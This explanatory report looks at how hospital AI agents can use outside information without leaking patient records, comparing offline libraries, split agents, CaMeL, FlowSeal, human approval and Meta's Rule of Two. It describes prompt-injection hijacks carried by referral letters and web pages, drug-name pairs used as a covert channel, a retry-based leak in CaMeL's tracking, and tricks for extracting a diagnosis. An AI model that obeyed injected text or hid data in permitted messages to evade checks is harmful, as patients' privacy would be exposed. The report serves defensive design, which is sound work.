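The models in that test read a database, not the live web, and a hospital can keep a database on its own network. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (Enda, Saito and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has run inside the closed network of Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan since 14 September 2026. Its model, Kimi K2.6, scored 480 out of 500 on Japan's medical licensing exam. But without access to the hospital's manuals, billing rules and treatment guidelines, it correctly answered only 10.7% of 180 questions about them. In almost all of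 those correct answers, the right response was that the information wasn't available.

By searching and reading copies stored in the hospital, the agent compensated for most of what it lacked without contacting any website. It answered 97.2% of questions correctly. A simpler system, which ran one search and gave the model the ten best passages, reached 81.3% and did badly on questions that involved counting or filtering, such as finding every diagnosis group with a hospital stay above a certain length. The developers wrote the questions to suit documents they had organised themselves, so other hospitals might not do as well.

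A small, well-chosen local library could be more useful to an agent than a connection to millions of papers, because finding the right document matters more than having many to search. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025) tested GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini on questions drawn from guidelines and research reviews. On questions the models first got wrong, accuracy rose to 79% with a summary of the correct study, 23% with the top three results from PubMed, and 10% with random summaries.

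### Reading the new guideline is not enough

A model can read an updated guideline and still give partly outdated advice. For *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,709 changes to medical recommendations. For each change, they gave 14 models the old recommendation and text from the new guideline, and GPT-5 graded the responses. The table shows the strongest model and three open models that a hospital could run on its own servers.

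| Model | Recognised the change | Gave clinically correct advice | Applied the change in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |

The models often missed a detail, such as which patients the new advice applies to or how strongly the guideline recommends it. Two clinicians reviewed 300 of Qwen3-4B's answers, and of the 144 that didn't apply the change in full, 61 were clinically wrong. Telling that model to prioritize the new evidence raised its share of correct advice slightly, to 82.6%, but made no clear difference to how often it applied the change in full.

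Live search wouldn't fix this, because the models already had the right text. For an important change, a pharmacist still has to read the guideline, whether the agent found it on the web or on the hospital's network.

### Jobs on other organisations' websites

Stored documents can replace a lot of web searching, but an agent can't use them to book an appointment. The table shows what happens to some common jobs if the agent can reach only the hospital's internal network.

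| Job | Without the internet | What staff have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Book a follow-up in the hospital's own clinic | The agent can still do it | Nothing extra |
| Book a scan through another clinic's website | The agent can't open the site | Make the booking |
| Check whether an insurer will pay for a treatment | The agent can't log in to the insurer's site | Look it up and enter the result |
| Ask the family doctor for a missing blood test | The agent can write the message but not send it | Check the draft and send it |
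| Analyse data with software the agent doesn't have | The agent can't download the software | Ask IT staff to install it |

Cached search doesn't help with most of these. An insurer's decision about one patient isn't on a public page, so no search provider has a copy of it. The agent would have to log in and send the patient's details.

If the agent can't connect to the insurer, a clerk has to send the same name, diagnosis and policy number that the agent would have sent. The hospital pays for the clerk's time, but a hidden instruction in a referral letter can't make the agent send the details somewhere else. A hospital that handles hundreds of insurance checks a day will probably look for a way to let the agent connect only to the insurer.

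Enda and colleagues removed web search from the Hokkaido agent, but blocking the internet also affected functions that have little to do with web pages. The agent writes and runs its own code, and programmers normally let such an agent download whatever software a task needs. Its code runs in a sandbox that can't reach the internet, so the team installed programs in advance for statistics, charts, medical images and old office files. Browsers often send speech to an outside company to turn it into text, so the team set up a speech-to-text program on the hospital's own computer.

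OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which turns off features such as Deep Research, involves a similar sacrifice in a commercial product.

Hospitals that use a supplier's agent can also lose web search because of their contract with the supplier, as with Copilot's Bing searches. An employee of a large healthcare organisation complained about this on Microsoft's forum, arguing that a search reveals the gist of the user's prompt even after Microsoft removes identifying details. The employee also speculated that Microsoft would promise HIPAA compliance if it fully trusted that removal.

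The employee wanted a version of Copilot that stayed inside Microsoft's protected service and received fresh web data every day. This is close to the cached search that OpenAI offers some healthcare customers. The forum comment shows that at least one hospital wants web information rather than the live connection itself, though it doesn't show how many others share the complaint.

### Tasks that lose very little

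A lot of work on medical records doesn't require the internet. An agent can summarise a hospital stay, find the date of a patient's last INR test or draft a discharge letter using only the record. In the warfarin example, three of the agent's four steps work the same without it.

*Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) measured how well models answer 21 kinds of question from patients' records. Average accuracy across models ranged from 62.8% on the hardest kind to 93.7% on the easiest. On the hardest kind, the best model got 98.7% right and the worst got 4.7%. A hospital would gain far more in this kind of work from choosing a good model than from connecting it to the internet.

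Enda and colleagues also tested their agent on five tasks with made-up data. It copied a scanned referral letter into a structured form in 36.5 seconds without an error, and took 38.8 seconds to analyse and chart a year of patients' falls. They ran each task only once, so the results show that the agent can do this work offline but not how often it makes mistakes. The agent can't yet open the hospital's records system either, so staff have to export the data and attach it.

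An agent can assign billing codes to a chart nearly as easily offline. It needs the current codes, but these change on a published schedule. The main set of US diagnosis codes, for example, gets a new edition every October, so staff can load it before it takes effect.

Without the internet, an agent can report what is in a patient's record more easily than it can give advice based on it. If the specialist asks for a list of the patient's medicines, the agent needs only the record. But if she asks which of them the patient should stop, the agent may rely on a guideline that has changed since the agent was trained.

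### Keeping a closed system up to date

The Hokkaido agent's library contains 7,954 files, and more than half of them cover billing and payment rules. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (2026) explains that to keep an agent's knowledge current, somebody has to add new evidence, give older material less weight, and remove outdated or retracted facts.

One new guideline can affect many answers. The 1,709 changed recommendations in Zeng and colleagues' study came from 308 guideline updates, or between five and six per update. Enda and colleagues stored guidance as ordinary files, so staff can update it by replacing the old file, without rebuilding a separate search database.

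Copying can also introduce mistakes. While checking their test, Enda and colleagues found that converting one document for the agent had introduced an error. They corrected it, but until then the agent would have repeated the error to everyone who asked.

The library needs daily updates for recalls and outbreak warnings, but a monthly check may be enough for most guidelines. If staff refresh everything once a month, a recall notice could arrive four weeks late, which is far too long for a contaminated drug. The agent should also show the date of whatever it cites, so that the specialist can tell when a warning about fluconazole might be out of date.

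Old guidelines are still worth keeping, in a separate and clearly labelled place. A hospital that investigates a complaint about treatment in 2022 needs the advice that applied then, and models often recall old advice incorrectly. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) found that models' accuracy on past versions of guidelines was 25% to 54% of their accuracy on current ones.

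An allowlist avoids some of this copying, but staff have to keep it current. If a drug regulator moves its guidance to a new address, the gateway will block the agent's requests until somebody notices and updates the list. Staff also have to remove addresses no longer in use, like the expired domain on Salesforce's list.

If a research group needs a statistics program that isn't on the agent's machine, someone has to check that the program is safe, copy it in and install later security fixes. If the group asks for a temporary connection instead, the hospital should record who asked for it, why, and when it ends. Without end dates, temporary connections accumulate, and after a few years the agent may have access to much more of the internet than anyone intended.

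### Staff who turn to unapproved tools

If the approved agent can't do something, staff can usually open a public chatbot in a browser. In December 2025, Wolters Kluwer (2026) surveyed 518 US health professionals, half administrators and half care providers. Forty percent had come across unapproved AI tools at work, 17% had used one, and one in ten had used one directly in a patient's care.

Among care providers who had used unapproved tools, 45% gave a faster workflow as their main reason, and Wolters Kluwer reports that another 24% wanted better features than the approved tools had. According to Healthcare Dive, nearly 40% of the administrators who used unapproved tools said that the tool worked better or that there was no approved product. According to the survey report, quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools*, staff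 want to follow the rules but will experiment with generic tools if their organisation offers nothing approved.

These answers make it plausible that a very limited agent would push some staff towards public chatbots, but they don't prove it, because the reported reasons aren't specific to web access. Wolters Kluwer also sells approved AI tools to hospitals, so it benefits if hospitals worry about unapproved ones.

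Departments can bring in unapproved tools too. Bettelheim (2026), in *Health care's emerging risk*, reports on a survey of 250 officials responsible for security and AI in healthcare, 72% of whom said that people were deploying AI tools or agents without formal approval from the IT department. The survey was done for Imprivata, a digital security company with an interest in the result. Bettelheim also describes a 2024 case in Ontario, in which an AI note-taking agent joined a meeting of hospital doctors through an old calendar invitation. It transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital.

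### The Johns Hopkins case

In October 2026, Johns Hopkins notified 3,182 patients that a worker had uploaded their data to an unapproved AI tool (Diaz, 2026, *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data*). The patients had been treated at Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center (Colon, 2026, *Johns Hopkins data exposure caused by employee using unauthorized AI tool*).

*Johns Hopkins Bayview Reports Data Breach Affecting More Than 3,100 Patients* (2026) reports that the employee uploaded a spreadsheet covering admissions and treatment between May and September 2026. It may have included names, treatment dates, record numbers, departments and medicines, but it contained no social security numbers or financial account details. The hospital discovered the upload during an internal review, told the employee to delete the file and the conversation, and asked the company that runs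 the tool to delete the data. It also retrained staff and began sending letters to patients on 22 October.

That report gives no motive for the upload. The employee may have had a good approved tool and ignored it, so the case isn't evidence that missing features drive staff to public chatbots. It does show how much data one person can expose without an agent. A careless web search by the hospital's own agent might reveal one patient's age and diagnosis, but this spreadsheet contained data on thousands of patients. Blocking the approved agent's internet access would not have prevented the upload, because the employee used a different tool.

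Staff can also upload data by accident. Healthcare Facilities Today's *Loma Linda University Health Experiences Data Breach via AI Tool* reports that a file of patient information went to an outside AI platform in May 2026 during an approved research study.

Many hospitals forbid such uploads. In July 2026, Fox and Whetstine (2026), the chief executive and chief information officer of the health system USA Health, reminded staff not to put patients' data into unapproved platforms, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The same message listed AI tools that staff were already allowed to use. A rule like this is easier to follow when staff have an approved way to do the work. A hospital that takes its agent offline should at least tell staff where to look up a drug warning and whom to ask when the agent can't finish a job.

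## Can an agent be partly connected and still protect records?

An AI agent can use outside information without exposing patients' records if something other than the agent controls what leaves the hospital. The hospital can copy public guidance into its own systems, give web searches to a second agent that never sees a record, use software that tracks patient data and blocks its release, or have a person approve each outgoing message. For a narrow task like the warfarin check, copying in guidance or using a separate search agent protects records best. Human approval is the weakest of these protections because people often miss leaks and approve almost everything.

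### Copying public guidance into the hospital

In *Empowering HIPAA-Compliant AI in Healthcare*, Microsoft's healthcare team suggests that hospitals that have turned off Copilot's web search use a connector that copies public websites into their own Microsoft 365 account. An administrator chooses the sites, such as those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health, and can exclude unsuitable pages. The connector builds a searchable index of the rest, and Copilot searches it as if the pages were the hospital's own files. Each connection can cover up to 50 websites.

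The connector copies a page about warfarin without using anything from a patient's record, so the copying reveals nothing about the patient. If the agent later searches the index for "woman 71 antiphospholipid syndrome warfarin fluconazole", those words stay in the hospital's Microsoft account and never reach Bing, which Microsoft's business associate agreement (BAA) doesn't cover. The records stay protected even if malicious instructions in a letter have taken control of the agent, as long as it has no other way to send data out.

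Like the Hokkaido hospital's library, the index needs regular updates and contains only what somebody chose to include. Microsoft's post includes demonstration videos but no test results, and Microsoft calls the method an "interim solution" while Copilot's own features develop.

Malicious instructions in an indexed page could still change the summary, so a drug regulator's site is safer than a site where anyone can post comments. Microsoft still receives the records as well.

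### Splitting the work between two agents

A hospital can also let one agent read records offline while another searches the web without seeing them. The drug check might then work like this:

1. The records agent reads the referral letter and the patient's record.
2. It fills in a form with two fields, which accept only names from the hospital's list of drugs.
3. Ordinary software checks the form and passes the two names to the search agent.
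4. The search agent looks up the interaction and returns a short answer with its source.
5. The records agent uses the answer in the summary.

Even if a malicious letter took over the records agent, the agent couldn't send an HIV result through the form, because the form has no field for one. A malicious web page could take over the search agent, but that agent has no records to steal.

The form matters as much as the split, because a records agent that could write its question as a free sentence might include the patient's age and village, as agents did in the tests described earlier. *Need to Know* (2026) tests a rewriter that runs locally and tries to remove unneeded private details from a question before a remote model receives it. It measures how much unneeded detail remains and whether a local model can still produce a good answer. A hospital should measure both too, since a question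 with all its details removed would leak nothing but be useless.

For some searches, an agent can leave private details out of the query and apply them to the results afterward. *PrivScope* (2026) tests this kind of design on finding providers for medical bookings. A trusted local program trims the request before a cloud model receives it, then combines the reply with private details that never left the device. The hospital agent that searched for a blood test clinic near the patient's village could instead ask for all the clinics in the county and pick the nearest one offline.

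The outside model can work on patient data without seeing it. *ClinQueryAgent* (2026) describes a system for studying population health in which the model handles only medical terms and writes a query such as "Diabetes 2 AND Semaglutide". Separate software runs the query on the records, and the user can check that the query matches the request. A specialist could use a system like this to find every patient who takes both warfarin and fluconazole, without sending any records to a model provider.

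### What a narrow question can still reveal

Two drug names usually reveal little about a patient, but some drugs are used almost entirely for one disease. A question about warfarin and an HIV drug reveals that somebody at the hospital probably has HIV. The search company also knows when the question arrived, so someone who knows which patients had appointments then might identify the patient.

Several questions together can reveal more about a patient than any one of them alone. *PrivMeSA* (2026) describes a local medical model that consults remote ones. The paper assumes that the remote models keep everything they receive and share it with each other, so it assesses privacy across all the outgoing messages together. It also considers links between separate episodes of care, because a patient who is anonymous in each one may be the only person who fits all of them. The hospital can reduce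 this risk by asking the search agent as few questions as possible and never attaching a patient number to them.

A hijacked records agent could also use the form to send coded messages. If the form accepts any two of 2,000 drugs, it allows about two million questions (2,000 × 1,999 ÷ 2), so each question can carry about 21 bits. That is far too little for a medical record, but a pair of drugs agreed in advance could mean "this patient has HIV". An attacker would have to see the question and know whom it concerned, so the danger is remote for most patients. The hospital could reduce it further by having ordinary software copy the drug names from the medicines list and having the specialist add any drug that appears only in the letter.

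The main drawback is inflexibility. Somebody has to design a form for each kind of question, and a search agent given only two drug names may miss advice for patients with poor kidney function. The hospital could add a kidney function field with the choices "normal" and "reduced", but every extra field reveals a little more about the patient.

### Labelling data and checking every action

Software can label each piece of data with its origin and the people who may read it, then check those labels before the agent acts. Computer scientists developed this technique, called information-flow control, long before language models.

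When an agent combines several sources, only people allowed to read every source may read the result, as Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. Suppose the psychiatrist and the specialist are allowed to read a psychiatric note, while the specialist and the family doctor are allowed to read the referral letter. Only the specialist may read a summary based on both, so the software would stop the agent from emailing it to the family doctor.

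Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, applies this idea to agents. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that it builds on his earlier proposal to use two models. A privileged model sees the user's request and plans the work, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but can't use tools.

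DeepMind's researchers found a flaw in the original proposal. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's email address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who can alter the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address, so that the agent follows the same plan but sends the document to the attacker.

To prevent this, CaMeL's privileged model writes its plan as a short computer program. Special software runs the program and tracks where every value came from. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), each value has tags for its sources and permitted readers, and the software checks the tags whenever the program calls a tool.

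Suppose the specialist uses CaMeL to summarise the referral letter and send the summary to the family doctor. CaMeL writes the plan before any model reads the letter, so hidden text can't add a step that fetches other patients' HIV results. If the letter contains a false email address for the doctor, the tags show that the address came from the letter, and the software can block the email or require the specialist's approval.

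CaMeL could also prevent a model provider from seeing records. The privileged model needs only the user's request, so it can run in the cloud while a smaller quarantined model reads the records on the hospital's own machines.

### How well CaMeL works

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) compared CaMeL with Randori, an agent they built on similar principles. They used 16 simulated banking tasks and ran CaMeL both with and without its data rules. The table combines results from two models for CaMeL and three for Randori.

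| System | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, rules off | 66.7–70.8% | 5 of 622 |
| CaMeL, rules on | 37.5% | 0 of 588 |
| Randori, rules on | 64.6–75.0% | 2 of 1,296 |

CaMeL's rules blocked every attack, but they also blocked about half the tasks it could otherwise complete, because many of those tasks involve acting on untrusted information. The completion rates are uncertain because there were so few tasks. Even without the rules, separating the two models stopped most attacks. In about two thirds of the task and attack combinations, the plan never included the action the attacker needed.

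Randori completed more tasks because its plan can approve the use of certain untrusted data in advance. Both successful attacks exploited this. The user had asked the agent to make a payment according to a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. A specialist who tells an agent to do whatever a referral letter asks would create the same weakness.

Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. CaMeL labels a value as secret when secret data causes the program to change it, but not when secret data causes the program to leave it alone, even though the unchanged value also reveals the secret. CaMeL also doesn't track the software that retries a failed plan. Whether a rule blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so an attacker who triggers many retries could learn the secret one bit at a time. Randori's developers wrote a computer-checked proof that its tracking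 has no gaps of this kind.

CaMeL takes work to set up. Each tool needs its own rules, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that developers also have to describe each tool's output format in advance, because CaMeL writes its plan before seeing any results. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, add that using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls. They point out that CaMeL trusts the user's request, so it wouldn't protect a specialist who pastes in a malicious prompt from a hacked colleague. They work for a security company, and some of their figures for the improvements they propose come from unpublished internal tests.

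### FlowSeal

FlowSeal, from September 2026, deals with people who trick an agent into sharing private data without prompt injection. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that knows a man's mental health diagnosis, which his ex-wife wants to find out. She could ask the agent to fill in its part of a shared document. She could give it a list of true and invented diagnoses and ask it to delete the wrong ones, leaving only the true ones. Or she could ask for a one-word reply by email while requesting the details on a shared page.

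Earlier defences instructed agents to get consent when somebody asked for private information. These tricks worked because the agent didn't recognise them as requests for information. FlowSeal moves the check outside the agent:

1. Before the agent starts, somebody registers each sensitive record with its owner and the people who may receive it. Software can do some of this automatically.
2. When the agent reads something, FlowSeal notes which sensitive records it contains. A summary inherits the restrictions on all its sources.
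3. When the agent tries to write or share something, FlowSeal pauses the action and checks the recipient. It allows trusted recipients and refuses blocked ones.
4. If it doesn't know the recipient, it sends the protected records and the proposed text to a separate model. That model doesn't see the conversation and answers only "SAFE" or "BLOCKED".
5. After a refusal, the agent can rewrite the text or ask the owner of the data for consent.

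The table shows the share of sensitive items that leaked in tests with fictional people, compared with a detailed set of privacy instructions.

| Trick | Instructions only | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in a shared document | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Deleting the false entries | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Splitting the request between email and a document | 43.8% | 2.2% |

With FlowSeal, the agent completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 44.7% under those instructions and 75.9% under the least restrictive ones. In a small test with live Gmail and Notion accounts, the deletion trick leaked 34.7% of sensitive items against another defence and none against FlowSeal. FlowSeal added about two cents to each run's cost.

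The separate model is essential. The agent completed no ordinary tasks when a rule that blocked everything for unknown recipients took the model's place. A rule that allowed everything let 24.9% of items leak through the shared document trick.

FlowSeal can also be too cautious. When the data's owner was willing to consent, the agent shared what it should have in only 32.7% of cases, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% for the other defences in that test. Shim and colleagues attribute this to the agent asking for consent less often. A hospital can't accept this for a referral, where failing to share a diagnosis could harm the patient. FlowSeal also released a health detail that nobody had registered as sensitive. Medical notes contain many such details, so a hospital would do better to protect the whole record.

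The hospital would have to make two changes to use FlowSeal for the drug check. First, it would have to treat web searches as sharing, because FlowSeal lets actions that read data go ahead without a check, and a search also sends words out. Second, it would have to make an exception for drug names. FlowSeal's rules require the separate model to block anything derived from a protected record, and "warfarin" and "fluconazole" come from the patient's record, so a strict reading would block even the harmless search. With that exception, the hospital would be relying on much the same narrow form as in the split design.

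### Asking a person to approve what goes out

A person could read each outgoing message and block any that reveals too much. In *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, Zhang, Guo and Li (2024) tested whether people notice such leaks. They asked 300 people in the United States to write a message, such as a therapist's Facebook post about the progress of treatment. Each person then saw an agent's version, which always contained sensitive details, and chose between the two. The researchers didn't mention privacy until everybody had chosen.

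People's own drafts disclosed 15.7% of the details they later rated as harmful to share. After they chose between their own draft and the agent's version, the figure rose to 55.0%, because 48.0% of them preferred the agent's version or thought both were good. Only 28.3% rejected the agent's version and gave privacy as a reason. Many of the others judged it on its tone or wording.

The participants weren't clinicians handling real records, and a trained specialist who knows to look for leaks would probably do better. But each participant reviewed only one message, just after writing their own, while a specialist might have to review dozens between appointments.

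Frequent permission requests make people less careful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of requests, up from the 93% it reported earlier. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that people miss dangerous ones. But in Anthropic tests described by the website Hyrax, testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands. These were programming commands, so the rates for medical messages could be quite different.

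Poorly designed approval requests make the problem worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't explain what the action would do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the information a person needs to judge an action may not be in the action itself. For instance, a search for a clinic near a village looks harmless unless the specialist remembers that the agent has already searched for the patient's age and drugs.

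A useful approval request would show the exact words to be sent, the recipient and earlier searches about the same patient, and would highlight anything from her record. The hospital should not treat past approvals as permission for future requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software workers, warns that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or pressure to finish.

The best remedy is to ask for approval less often. Kolluri and colleagues used data labels to decide when an agent needs approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, an ordinary agent that asked before every important action needed about 48 approvals across a set of office, travel and banking tasks. Adding labels cut this to about 32 without reducing the number of tasks completed. Their own agent, which plans around the labels, needed roughly a third as many approvals as the ordinary one. A user can also approve a source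 once, such as an email containing ten jobs, and let the agent do all ten, but a careless approval then lets through ten actions.

### Which designs still work if the model is deceived?

The table compares the designs when an attacker controls what the agent tries to do. It assumes that the agent has no other way to send data out.

| Design | What still protects the record | What depends on judgement |
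|---|---|---|
| Guidance copied into the hospital | The agent has no connection to the outside | A person chooses which pages to copy |
| Split agents with a fixed form | Only listed drug names can leave | A person decides which fields the form needs |
| CaMeL | Software blocks actions that break its rules, apart from the gaps in its tracking | People write the rules and approve exceptions |
| FlowSeal | Software sends each message for an unknown recipient to a separate check | A model decides whether the text reveals a record |
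| Human approval | Nothing leaves until somebody approves it | A person has to notice the leak |

FlowSeal's check always runs, but a model still makes the decision. Shim and colleagues didn't test it against prompt injection, and an attacker might get the agent to write text that misleads the separate model too. FlowSeal is a good extra safeguard for messages that must be in free text, such as a letter to a family doctor. For a search that needs only two drug names, a fixed form is simpler and gives a stronger guarantee.

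### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta, the company that owns Facebook, has published a guideline that can help a hospital choose among these designs. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's "lethal trifecta" and the similar rule for Chromium. It advises that an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
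- it can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three shouldn't work alone. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer needs another reliable way to check them.

Splitting the drug check between two agents follows this rule fairly well. The search agent reads untrusted pages and contacts websites but has no private data. The records agent reads untrusted letters and private records but can't send anything outside except the two drug names.

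Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changing things as well as sending data out. Saving a summary in the patient's record is a change, so an offline records agent still has all three properties. Under Meta's rule, the specialist should check the summary before it becomes part of the record.

An agent can also switch properties during a session. Meta's example is an agent that uses the internet first, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The hospital agent could collect guidance on common drugs each morning, lose its connection, and then open the first patient's record. It would have no guidance on any drug it hadn't expected.

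Critics think the rule relies too much on human approval. Evoke Security (2025), a security company, objects that it "shifts the burden to the user, which we know fails". The evidence on approval fatigue largely supports this objection, and Meta itself warns that users may confirm a warning without thinking.

Meta's diagram is also too reassuring. According to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), it labels any combination of two properties "Safe". In its text, Meta makes the much weaker claim that the rule avoids the most serious consequences of prompt injection, but not an agent's own mistakes or misinformation in its answers. An agent that reads a malicious letter and a patient's record, and can only show its answer to the specialist, has just two of the properties but could still leave the fluconazole out of the summary.
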